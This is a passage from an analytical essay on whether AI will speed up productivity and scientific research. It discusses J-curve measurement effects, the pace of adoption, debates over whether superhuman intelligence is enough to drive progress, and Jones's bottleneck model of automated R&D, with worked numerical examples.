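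| Year | Output in the accounts | Redesign work, not counted | Measured productivity growth | True productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 91.8 | 10.2 | −8% | 2% |
| 3 | 105.0 | 0 | 14% | 2% |
| 4 | 107.1 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

In year 2, the accounts show the same number of people producing less, although the firm is getting better at its work. In year 3, measured productivity jumps, mostly because the ten employees return to production. The rest of the jump is the extra unit, which the accounts count as higher productivity because they don't record the asset that produced it. Across an economy, firms make these investments at different times, so the dip and the recovery are smoother and can take many years. A graph of the measurement error over time looks like the letter J.

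Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden assets. If a firm's market value rises by more than it spends on computers, they attribute part of the excess to the training and reorganisation that came with the computers. After this adjustment, they estimate that the level of American total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The official statistics therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those thirteen years, a substantial error but far too small to conceal a boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI's own effect on the statistics was small but growing.

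The method has a weakness that matters more now than it did then. Investors may also pay a high price for a firm because they expect it to have a monopoly, or because they are too optimistic. If AI shares are overpriced, the method will indicate valuable hidden assets where none exist.

The theory also makes it hard to tell a promising technology from a disappointing one, because productivity growth would be weak both if firms were preparing for large gains and if the technology were no good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, which they associate with the economist Robert Gordon. Only the later recovery in productivity growth distinguishes the two, so it is important to know whether that recovery has begun for AI.

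### AI adoption and productivity in 2026

Adoption figures alone don't show how much a technology has changed the firms that use it. The Census Bureau reported that 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026, but this figure counts a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. The figures for factory power had the same limitation. In 1909 a motor that turned an old line shaft counted as electric power, though it had changed almost nothing about the factory.

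Early in 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the recovery was under way. He estimated that American output per hour had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, roughly twice its average over the previous decade, and suggested that firms were starting to collect the returns on their earlier investments. Other estimates for the year were lower. His figure relied partly on a downward revision to the number of new jobs. Such estimates are fragile because productivity is output divided by hours, and statisticians keep revising both for years. If they cut their estimate of hours by half a percent, productivity growth rises by about half a point.

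Economists also disagree about which measure to use. Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment, and also when firms run their existing staff and machines harder, as they often do in a boom. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series for total factor productivity that removes both effects. If output per hour grows by 2.7 percent, with 1 point coming from extra equipment and 0.7 from harder use, the adjusted series shows growth of 1 percent. Both numbers are correct, but the adjusted one is closer to what Bostrom meant by technological progress. The distinction is especially important during a data-centre building boom, because the new equipment can raise output per hour before AI has improved anyone's methods.

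Neither measure isolates AI's contribution. Because the adjusted series leaves out most spending on training and reorganisation, the J-curve effect could be lowering it too. A low adjusted figure is therefore consistent with Brynjolfsson's view, at least for a few years.

One good year is weak evidence of a lasting change. The surge in manufacturing after 1919 lasted a decade and reached nearly every industry. Harberger distinguished productivity growth that spreads evenly across the economy from growth concentrated in a few industries. If AI is starting to work as a general-purpose technology, productivity growth should speed up across many industries, including those that don't make software or build data centres. In the spring of 2026, employers' demand for AI skills was still concentrated in the information sector, which does not look much like an even spread.

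### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which both transformed the economy. "Normal" here means that people and institutions will adapt to AI gradually and stay in control of it, not that its effects will be minor.

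Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several processes that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a better method, such as a new kind of model, and developers turn it into products. Individuals start to use the products, and eventually organisations change their structure, rules and habits to take advantage of them. Rapid progress in the first process does not guarantee rapid progress in the last, which they think depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. They cite the history of electric factories in support.

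Narayanan and Kapoor also think that counting AI users makes adoption look faster than it is. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most of them used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had seemed accurate to its developer. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test the next such tool slowly, even if it is much better.

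Their evidence on use is from 2024, before the AI systems of 2026 that can work on a task for hours. But the argument about organisations doesn't depend on that evidence, because a hospital would need time to decide who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes even if the system rarely made any.

### Could AI help with its own adoption?

One of the two main reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity is that customers need less new equipment. A factory owner had to scrap a building to get the full benefit of motors, whereas an insurance company can use an AI model through the computers it already has. Data centres are expensive, but the AI company or its suppliers pay for them, and thousands of customers share them. If David is right that serviceable old plants were the main obstacle to electrification, AI should face a smaller obstacle.

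This reply is weaker than it looks, because the first step in electrification was easy too. Many manufacturers attached a motor to their existing shafts but gained little because they kept everything else the same. An insurance company's equivalents of the shafts are its approval procedures, old databases and departments that each handle one part of a claim. These still function, and replacing them costs money and disrupts work. The investments that Brynjolfsson and colleagues set out to measure for computers were largely of this kind.

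The second reason is more serious because it applies to those investments as well. An AI system can write the software that connects two databases, document how a department works, and draft training material for its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. If AI does this work well, the hidden investment becomes cheaper, the dip in the J-curve becomes shallower, and the recovery comes sooner. The effect would grow as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people doing the work of adaptation, so it weakens as machines take over more of that work.

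How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends on which steps take the most time. Writing the software may take a few months, while managers may need two years to agree on which department will lose staff. Regulators and unions may also have to agree, and customers have to trust the result. AI can prepare material for these decisions but can't make people accept them. However, an economy can change without old firms reforming themselves. New firms can design their work around AI from the beginning, much as new factories adopted unit drive, and take customers from the old ones. The pace then depends on how quickly new firms can grow, which is slow in heavily regulated fields and quick in software.

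Industries such as insurance and law would make a good test of whether equipment or organisations held up earlier technologies, because they need little physical equipment but have elaborate organisations. AI should change these industries almost as fast as it changes software development if equipment was the obstacle, but much more slowly if organisations were, even when the models can do the work.

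Records of individual projects would be more direct evidence. Researchers could compare firms that bought similar AI systems in 2024 and in 2026, measuring how long each took to reorganise and how many hours its employees and consultants spent on it. If both fell sharply, among established firms as well as new ones, that would support the view that AI can do much of the adaptation itself. If the hours fell but the total time did not, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the cause of the delay, because firms would still be waiting for people to agree. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI can't show either pattern.

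## What machine researchers cleverer than humans would bring

Bostrom's second premise is that machines cleverer than humans would do research more effectively. "Cleverer" can mean several things. A machine might think faster than a person, run in many copies at once, know more fields than anyone could learn in a lifetime, or have better judgement about which questions are worth asking and what a strange result means.

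In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans do work that other animals can't. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually lead to the others, since a very fast machine, for instance, could use its time to design a wiser one. He has no separate form for wide knowledge, although it matters a lot in research.

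A machine could have one of these advantages without the rest. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI's intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale. Neither an excellent IQ test score nor an obvious blunder is therefore a reliable guide to a system's other abilities. For example, a system could have learned every paper in immunology and still pick dull research questions.

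### Instruments and researchers

A machine researcher would itself make the choices that scientists now make when they use their tools. An astronomer decides where to point a telescope and what the image shows. A statistics package does some of the reasoning, because it calculates whether a drug's apparent effect could be due to chance, but a person still chooses the data and the test, and decides what to do about the answer. Given the aim of finding out why a crop fails, a machine researcher would pick an experiment, run it or order it from a laboratory, and use the result to choose the next one.

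A hundred machine researchers add to research effort the way newly hired scientists do, whereas a biologist with a hundred microscopes can look through only one at a time.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, mostly treat AI as an instrument and compare it with the microscope. They cite the philosopher Ian Hacking, who held that people need practice with a microscope before they can tell real structures from flaws in the preparation. In one of their examples, a defendant's appearance strongly predicted whether a judge would order detention before trial, but nobody knew which features mattered. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan had an algorithm alter mug shots to make release more likely, then asked people to describe the change. People noticed differences in how well groomed and how full the faces were. They had to put the pattern the algorithm had found into words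 before anyone could test it.

Agrawal and colleagues take as a working assumption that science will need human judgement for at least the next ten years or so, but some recent systems already fall between instrument and researcher. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith describes an OpenAI project in which thousands of AI agents each studied the effects of disrupting one gene in the mouse brain. They searched the literature and proposed explanations, which is much of what a junior researcher does. The project team thought this work would have taken people months to a year. But other scientists had already collected the data, and the explanations still need testing in a laboratory.

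### More copies and faster thought

Smith argued in October 2026 that human brains no longer limit the supply of researchers. Universities can train more scientists, but the most able people tend to go into research first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. He cites Ekerdt and Wu, who estimated in 2024 that this effect had lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37 to 53 percent. Copies of a machine researcher are all equally able, and each starts with everything the original has learned. Smith reasons that if an AI agent can work as an autonomous researcher, people can add researchers by building more chips and data centres. Scientific advances would then raise income, which would pay for more of both.

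A data centre full of such copies would resemble the "country of geniuses" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted. But a hundred times as many researchers would probably not make a hundred times as much progress. In the idea production function, progress rises with S^λ, where S is the number of researchers and λ is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, which matches the congestion between research firms in the baseline simulation of *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a hundredfold rise in researchers gives a tenfold rise in progress (100^0.5 = 10). If λ is 0.75, progress rises about 32-fold.

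The right value for machines could be lower or higher than for people. Copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, which would make duplication worse. But they could share their notes immediately, whereas human scientists often learn what their rivals have tried only when a paper appears. Much also depends on how the copies divide the work. Smith points out that even if many agents can't solve a single problem much faster, they can work on many different questions at once. A hundred agents working on a hundred different diseases will hardly overlap, unlike a hundred trying to prove the same theorem, but duplication becomes severe when there are more agents than good questions.

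Speeding up a researcher's thinking avoids the duplication that can come from adding more researchers. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster gets through a century of thinking in a year, and each step can build on the last. If everything else in research sped up as well, progress would be a hundred times faster rather than ten. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately might be only a bit faster than one. The difference is smaller for work that depends on luck, such as screening a thousand unrelated compounds, where ten people at ten benches are about as good as one person working ten times as fast.

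Faster thinking would not speed up the rest of research. To a biologist who thought a hundred times faster, waiting three weeks for a cell culture would feel like nearly six years. She could plan her next hundred experiments in the meantime, but without knowing the result. Extra copies of a machine researcher could run many cultures at once if they had the laboratories, though each culture would still take three weeks.

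### Wider knowledge

Human researchers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who devised the idea production function) bases a theory of innovation on this fact in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009). Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years for inventing, or they can specialise, which forces them to work in teams. For example, Ted Hoff conceived the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, and Federico Faggin was probably the only person who did.

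Jones found signs of both responses in American patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by the late 1990s, and it rose in all 36 technological categories he examined. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, although he could find birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents.

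Machine researchers would escape most of this burden. Once developers have trained a system on the literature, every copy has that knowledge, and one system could know both computer architecture and chip design. How much this would speed up research depends on why research productivity has been falling. If the main cause is that people need ever more education, φ should be higher for machines than for humans. But if it is mainly that earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, machines will face the same shortage. Growth figures alone aren't enough to tell which cause matters more, because in Jones's model the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as a shortage of easy discoveries.

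The essay *against the burden of knowledge* disputes the theory itself, arguing that a discovery can reduce what the next generation has to learn. When astronomers replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with ellipses, for example, they no longer needed the epicycles their predecessors had worked hard to master. No doubt this happens, but it didn't happen often enough to stop inventors from forming larger teams over the period Jones studied.

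Wide knowledge also helps researchers combine ideas from different fields. For early screening, for example, medical researchers adopted algorithms that astronomers had used to sharpen the Hubble Space Telescope's blurred first images. Agrawal and colleagues treat scientific discovery as a search through combinations of ideas. Ten ideas can form 1,023 combinations, including each idea on its own, and twenty can form more than a million, so no team could check them all. In their model, the number of combinations that a team can search grows only in proportion to the number of ideas, from about 7 with ten ideas to about 14 with twenty. AI in the model points the team to better combinations, which raises the growth rate of knowledge but doesn't make that rate keep rising.

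That result depends heavily on the limit on search. If AI instead let the searchable number grow by 0.1 percent for every 1 percent increase in possible combinations, then by Agrawal and colleagues' formula a team with 100 ideas could search about 10,000 combinations, and a team with 200 could search more than 10 million. They acknowledge that models of this type produce explosive growth very easily. They deliberately rule it out, partly because countries have found it so hard to raise their long-run growth rates even slightly, and they would call a rise from 2 to 4 percent transformational. Their caution is sensible given the history of human research, but nobody knows how far that history applies to machine researchers.

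Firms might also choose not to combine distant ideas, even when AI makes it possible. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, the economists Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci model firms that choose how dissimilar the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations fail more often but pay better when they work. AI makes them easier, but it also helps a firm's rivals, so a successful inventor has less time to profit before a newer product takes over. An invention that combines more distant ideas shortens that time further because it gives rivals more to build on.

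In the baseline simulation by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms become more adventurous until AI does about 80 percent of research tasks, then return to safer combinations. With different parameters, this retreat begins at about 25 percent. Knowledge grows faster and faster with automation in the baseline, but in the alternative version its growth slows once AI does more than about 70 percent of the tasks. The parameters are illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. The mechanism also applies only to inventors who profit from a temporary monopoly, so a university department has much less reason to retreat.

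### Better judgement

Better judgement can reduce the number of experiments a discovery requires. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a team seeking a molecule that binds to a faulty protein. If one in a thousand of the candidates the team picks works, it should expect to run about a thousand tests. If a better model raises the success rate to one in ten, the team should expect to run about ten. Good predictions therefore save time spent waiting for experiments, which faster thought could not do. But the team still has to run at least one test, and the successful molecule still has to go through clinical trials.

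Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says a problem suits this approach when there are too many candidates to check, success has a clear measure, and experiments or simulations can supply plenty of data. Choosing a research question or explaining an anomaly often fails to meet the last two conditions. Agrawal and colleagues expect humans to keep an advantage in such work. They cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that people know more than they can tell and that scientists' personal commitment to a problem helps them guess well.

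The human advantage at forming hypotheses can shrink quickly, as one of Agrawal and colleagues' own examples shows. They consider the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from two or three examples, a perfect case of forming a hypothesis. AI systems at first scored only a few percent on the second version of the test, released in 2025. By January 2026 the best of them scored 54 percent, against about 60 percent for an individual human. Still, every ARC puzzle has a known answer, and a system that solves them well might not be able to tell which of a hundred anomalies deserves a year's work. Smith concedes that AI seems to be improving more slowly at open-ended conceptual research and that people may still have to supply some of it, but he would bet against that lasting much longer.

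It is harder to say whether a better mind would find things that many ordinary minds would miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) offers two examples from board games. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky presumes that the crowd did badly because human speech is a slow way to connect brains. Later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned about the game.

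The discovery of DNA's structure suggests that exceptional talent sometimes speeds up research only slightly. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* notes that Watson and Crick were racing other scientists, and thinks that anyone competent with the right tools would have found the structure within a few months. If so, their talent brought the discovery forward by a few months. In Go the gain was at least centuries, since generations of strong players had not found what AlphaGo Zero found. But Go is unusually favourable because its rules never change and each practice game is a quick experiment with a definite result. In much of biology, experiments tend to be slow and their results ambiguous.

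### The objection from "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a post from about 2008 on the blog The Technium, he criticizes a scenario in which a superhuman AI learns to design proteins within hours, emails its orders to laboratories and has advanced nanotechnology two days later. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run the experiments, and the speed of living cells limits how quickly they can be done. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, he argues, because they would have to check their simulations against real particles.

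François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that most human intelligence resides in civilisation, in its books, tools and institutions, and that a superhuman brain would not change the pace of progress much. In the essay, which Yudkowsky quotes at length, Chollet points out that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a small vocabulary and no writing. He adds that even now, people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional control over their circumstances or solve the world's major problems. In an AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he accepts that one can speed up any problem-solving process, but says that some other part of the system then becomes the bottleneck.

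Yudkowsky replies that we can learn little from human geniuses about what machines could do, because all humans have nearly the same brain. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. He thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which made an enormous practical difference, is a better guide. He also argues that needing some experience doesn't mean needing so much that progress must be slow. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster and who have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He suggests that they might make progress fifty times faster, but this is a guess about a field whose experiments run on computers.

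Developers train AI systems on much of what civilisation has written down, so machine researchers would start with the books that the gifted ancient human in Chollet's example lacked. His example works well against a mind that has to start from nothing, but less well against these machines. They would still start without unwritten skills, such as a technician's sense that a cell culture looks wrong. Human culture also doesn't explain everything, since a chimpanzee raised around books doesn't become a scientist.

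Kelly's point about data is harder to answer. AlphaFold predicts protein structures that laboratories would otherwise have to work out by slow experiments, but it learned to do so from structures that scientists had already determined experimentally over decades. Kelly argues that no comparable body of data exists for ageing, and a cleverer machine would have to help collect it.

Chollet expects science to keep advancing at a roughly steady pace, even with AI. Kelly expects no burst of discoveries in the day or the year after a smarter-than-human machine appears, but he hopes that research will speed up significantly and that machines will generate questions no human would ask. Yudkowsky expects intelligent machines to find ways around most bottlenecks, perhaps by building their own biological machinery instead of waiting for human industry. Kelly and Yudkowsky agree that cleverer machines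 would speed up research, but disagree about how many slow experiments those machines would still need. That number is probably very different for chip design and for human ageing.

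## Why research speeds up less than its fastest task

Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree about how many slow experiments a very intelligent machine would still need. Benjamin Jones, the economist who developed the burden-of-knowledge theory, has worked out how much such slow steps would matter. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and running an experiment, and calculates how speeding up some of them with AI affects research as a whole. The answer depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive machines are at them, and how badly the remaining tasks hold up the whole process.

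### Which kind of average

Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and a laboratory's output at one rises from 1 to 100 while its output at the other stays at 1. The project's gain depends on the type of average that combines the two outputs. Jones represents the type of average by a parameter θ (theta).

| θ | Kind of average | Average of 1 and 100 | Average of 1 and infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
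| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | The smaller number | 1 | 1 |

The lower θ is, the more the slowest tasks determine total output. At θ = −1, raising output at the improved task from 100 to infinity barely changes the total. Jones (2026) put this as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

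His full formula resembles the idea production function:

dZ/dt = a Z^φ × [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, from the efficiency of a solar cell to survival with a particular cancer, and r is their output at each task. The constant a and the exponent φ work as before. The average in brackets replaces research effort.

In this model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. "Machines" include telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine only where it gets more done per dollar than a person would. Wages, machine prices and the laboratory's budget are fixed, and the laboratory divides its budget among tasks to make progress as fast as possible. Cheap copies of a machine researcher get more done for the same money, so they count as higher machine productivity.

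### Infinitely productive machines

The case of θ = −1 describes a laboratory that does its tasks one after another, so its overall speed is the harmonic mean of its speeds at the separate tasks. Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law. If a program takes 100 seconds and faster hardware can eliminate 80 of them, the other 20 remain, so the program can run at most five times as fast.

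A laboratory can beat this limit by moving money from tasks that have become cheap to tasks that haven't. Suppose a laboratory spends $12 million a year and finishes a project in twelve months. A third of its budget, $4 million, goes on machines, about the same as the share of research spending in rich countries that doesn't go on staff. At θ = −1, when the budget is divided in the best way, each task's share of the money equals its share of the time. (A task takes time equal to its unit cost divided by the spending on it. Total time is shortest when spending is proportional to the square root of unit cost, which makes each task's time proportional to that square root too.) So the machine tasks take four months and the human tasks eight.

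If the machines became infinitely productive, the four months would disappear. The laboratory could also move the $4 million to people, raising spending on them from $8 million to $12 million and cutting their eight months to five and a third. Progress would then be 2.25 times as fast (twelve months divided by five and a third), which is the result Jones gets.

By the same reasoning, if u is the share of present spending that goes on tasks AI does not improve, research can speed up by at most a factor of 1/u² when θ = −1. In the example, u is two thirds, so the limit is 1/(2/3)² = 2.25.

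Even this ceiling is too high, because it assumes that buildings and microscopes also become infinitely productive. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, it improves tasks that make up a sixth of spending, so u is five sixths and the ceiling falls to 1.44.

If machines become k times as productive and their share of spending is s, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/√k)². With s at one third, machines that are 10 times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines that are 100 times as productive make it 2.0 times as fast. Infinitely productive machines would make it 2.25 times as fast, so these finite improvements achieve most of the possible gain. For small improvements, a 1 percent rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by about s percent, or a third of a percent here.

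In general, the ceiling is 1/u raised to the power 1 − 1/θ, so it is sensitive to θ. With u at two thirds, perfect machines would speed up research 3.4 times at θ = −1/2, 1.8 times at θ = −2, and 1.5 times if the slowest task alone set the pace. In this last case, the whole gain comes from the money the laboratory no longer spends on machines.

Extra money does not shorten every task, however. It cannot make cells divide faster, for instance. If the human tasks in the example took eight months regardless of spending, each project would take eight months, which is only 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could use the spare money to run 1.5 times as many projects at once, and so still finish 2.25 times as many a year, but only if the projects are independent. If each project needs the result of the last, the laboratory finishes only 1.5 times as many a year.

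### Taking over human tasks

AI can also take over tasks that people now do. Jones starts from a position in which machines do half of all tasks for a third of the spending, and then lets both the automation share and machine productivity rise. If g is the old automation share and G the new one, progress at θ = −1 speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − s)(1 − G)/(1 − g) + (s/√k)(G/g)]²

The first term in the brackets is the delay from the tasks that people keep, and the second is the delay from the tasks that machines do. (For other values of θ, the square becomes the power 1 − 1/θ, and √k becomes k to the power θ/(θ − 1).)

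The first term sets the ceilings, because the second falls to zero when machines are infinitely productive. If AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, people still do three quarters of the work that used to take two thirds of spending, so u is one half and progress can be at most 4 times as fast. If AI takes over nine tenths, u falls to one fifteenth and the ceiling rises to 225. The table also gives results for machines with finite productivity.

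| Share of present human tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Jones uses a tenfold speed-up as his threshold for "transformative" AI, since growth rose by a factor of ten to twenty with the Industrial Revolution. At θ = −1, AI can't reach this threshold until it takes over about 53 percent of human tasks, however productive it is at them. At exactly half, the speed-up can't exceed 9. Just past 53 percent, the machines have to be extremely productive to reach the threshold. When AI does 80 percent of the tasks humans do now, machines about ten times as productive as today's are enough.

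So once machines are fairly good, extending them to more tasks speeds up research more than making them better at the tasks they already do. When machines are 10 times as productive and do half of the human tasks, the speed-up is 4.1. Making them infinitely productive raises it to 9, while extending them to 90 percent of the tasks instead raises it to 14.

Automating more tasks helps little, though, unless machines are cheaper than people for the same work. Jones's starting position implies that machines do about four times as much per dollar as people, and full automation at that level multiplies progress by only 2.25. If machines cost as much as people, automating everything would gain nothing. These results are for progress per dollar. Jones holds the budget fixed, so he leaves out the larger research workforce that a country could build from machines.

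The ceiling of 225 is also too high for any field that uses much physical equipment. Suppose again that AI does only half of the existing machine tasks, so that a sixth of spending still goes on ordinary equipment that hasn't improved. When AI takes over nine tenths of human tasks, u is then one sixth plus one fifteenth, and the ceiling drops from 225 to 18. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over about 78 percent of human tasks instead of half. Jones mentions that ordinary equipment would make large speed-ups harder to achieve, but he gives this correction too little attention, since laboratories spend a lot on things other than computers and staff.

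Jones thinks smaller speed-ups still matter. If total factor productivity grew at 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8 percent, a speed-up by a factor of 1.44, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today, rather than about 15 times. This calculation assumes that growth stays at 2.6 percent. But he accepts that φ is probably below 1 for the economy as a whole, so the boost from a single burst of better AI would fade.

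### Mathematics and drug development

The same AI could transform one field but help another only slightly. As an invented example, suppose it becomes perfect at tasks that account for 95 percent of spending in pure mathematics but only 30 percent in drug development. At θ = −1, the ceiling on the speedup is 400 for mathematics and 2 for drug development.

Cancer drug design shows where the other 70 percent might go. Researchers have to identify the mutation that drives the cancer and learn what the affected protein does in a living cell. Then they have to find a compound that disrupts the protein without serious side effects, and test candidates in cells, animals and finally people. AlphaFold helps with the protein's structure, which is one part of an early step. Particle physicists are similarly limited by their dependence on colliders.

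In his 2026 talk, Jones expected AI to have its biggest effects on jobs already done entirely on a computer, such as coding and algorithm design. Some desk research, however, also depends on outside approval. An economist who wants to use confidential American census records, whether a human or a brilliant AI, has to wait for a proposal to be approved, work through a designated data centre, and wait again for the results to be cleared before publishing them.

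For mathematics, the formula gives a large but unreliable number. If people kept 10 percent of the work instead of 5, the ceiling would fall from 400 to 100, and if they kept 2 percent, it would rise to 2,500. Nobody can measure the remaining share that precisely in advance, so we can conclude little more from the model than that research in such a field would be much faster. For drug development, where u is large, a small error in u changes the result little.

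### Is θ really about −1?

The main statistical evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated a formula of this kind separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. At that value, two researchers who would score 1 and 9 alone should score about 1.8 together, rather than their average of 5.

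But these estimates come from differences between the people on a team. Jones says so in a footnote and argues that the same analytic principles apply to machines. Perhaps they do, but a weak co-author can hold a team back in ways that a slow task would not. A strong researcher may have to correct the weak one's mistakes, for example, or may put more effort into projects with better partners. Even if θ is right for people, a laboratory may find it easier to replace a slow experiment with a fast computer than to make up for a poor colleague. The study makes bottlenecks in research more believable, but it is much weaker support for the exact value of −1, which puts the tenfold threshold at half of human tasks. By Jones's formula, the threshold would be about 30 percent at θ = −1/2 and 68 percent at θ = −2.

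Jones also cites historical evidence. A statistics package can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand. Regressions are a large part of what economists do, yet economics does not seem to have advanced ten times faster since the software arrived. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, but cosmologists still struggle with dark matter and biologists with many diseases. Jones reasons that if θ were zero or higher, such improvements should have made progress explode.

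This is a reasonable argument against θ being near zero, though he concedes that progress in economics is hard to measure. But research productivity has been falling almost everywhere economists have looked, so progress may have held steady in the computer age only because powerful software offset the growing difficulty of the problems. The telescope is an even less convincing example. Unsolved problems in cosmology do not show that telescopes failed to speed up astronomy, and astronomers would not know about dark matter if they still relied on the naked eye.

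A simpler test is whether failure at one task ruins the whole project. A rocket without an engine doesn't fly, however good its other parts are, so θ is zero or below. Many research projects are like this too, but we can't use the test to determine whether θ is −1 or −1/10. At −1/10, perfect machines doing only the tasks machines do today would speed up research 86-fold.

### When the list of tasks changes

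In the model, the list of tasks is fixed and improving one task does not affect the others. Neither assumption fits research very well, and relaxing them can raise or lower the predicted speedup.

New tools often create new work for people. In her discussion of the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall gives the example of particle physics, where computers took over enormous calculations but, by her account, the share of important tasks done by people has stayed high. Similarly, when a program proposes thousands of new materials, people still have to make and test them. If this always happens, the automation share could level off well below what one would predict from a list of researchers' current tasks.

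Better thinking can reduce the amount of slow work. In Agrawal and colleagues' example of the faulty protein, a good model might cut the tests needed to find a working molecule from a thousand to ten. Suppose that a laboratory spends half its money on tests and half on analysis, and that AI becomes perfect at the analysis. At θ = −1, research speeds up fourfold. If the AI's better choices also cut the number of tests needed to a tenth, research speeds up fortyfold, even though people still carry out every test and each is as slow and expensive as before.

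A researcher could include this effect in the formula by treating experiments as ten times as productive. Jones's thought experiments leave it out, because in them AI improves only the tasks it performs. In the example, this omission matters more than any plausible adjustment to θ. Better choices help less where the slow step is unavoidable, as in clinical trials and collider experiments.

AI might also remove some slow tasks. If computer simulations of cells became accurate enough, biologists could skip many experiments on real cells. Jones takes the share of tasks that are automated as given. If AI itself raises that share by inventing simulations, robots and instruments, automating a minority of tasks could be enough to start the process.

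### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei puts great weight on this possibility. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) introduced the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence", which Jones takes up. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when everything else stays the same. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring pilots. He wants people to ask the same about extra intelligence, and to find out what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

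The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He repeats this definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Amodei rejects the idea that such machines would transform the world within days, and his list of obstacles overlaps a good deal with Jones's bottlenecks:

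- Cells, animals, hardware and people react at their own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws and habits slow things down, including the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits, such as the minimum energy that a computation needs.

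He disagrees with Jones about how long the obstacles last. Only the physical laws are absolute. The others restrict intelligent machines severely at first, but he expects the machines to find more and more ways around them. They might develop a test on cells that replaces experiments on live animals, design a larger accelerator, or make the trial system more efficient.

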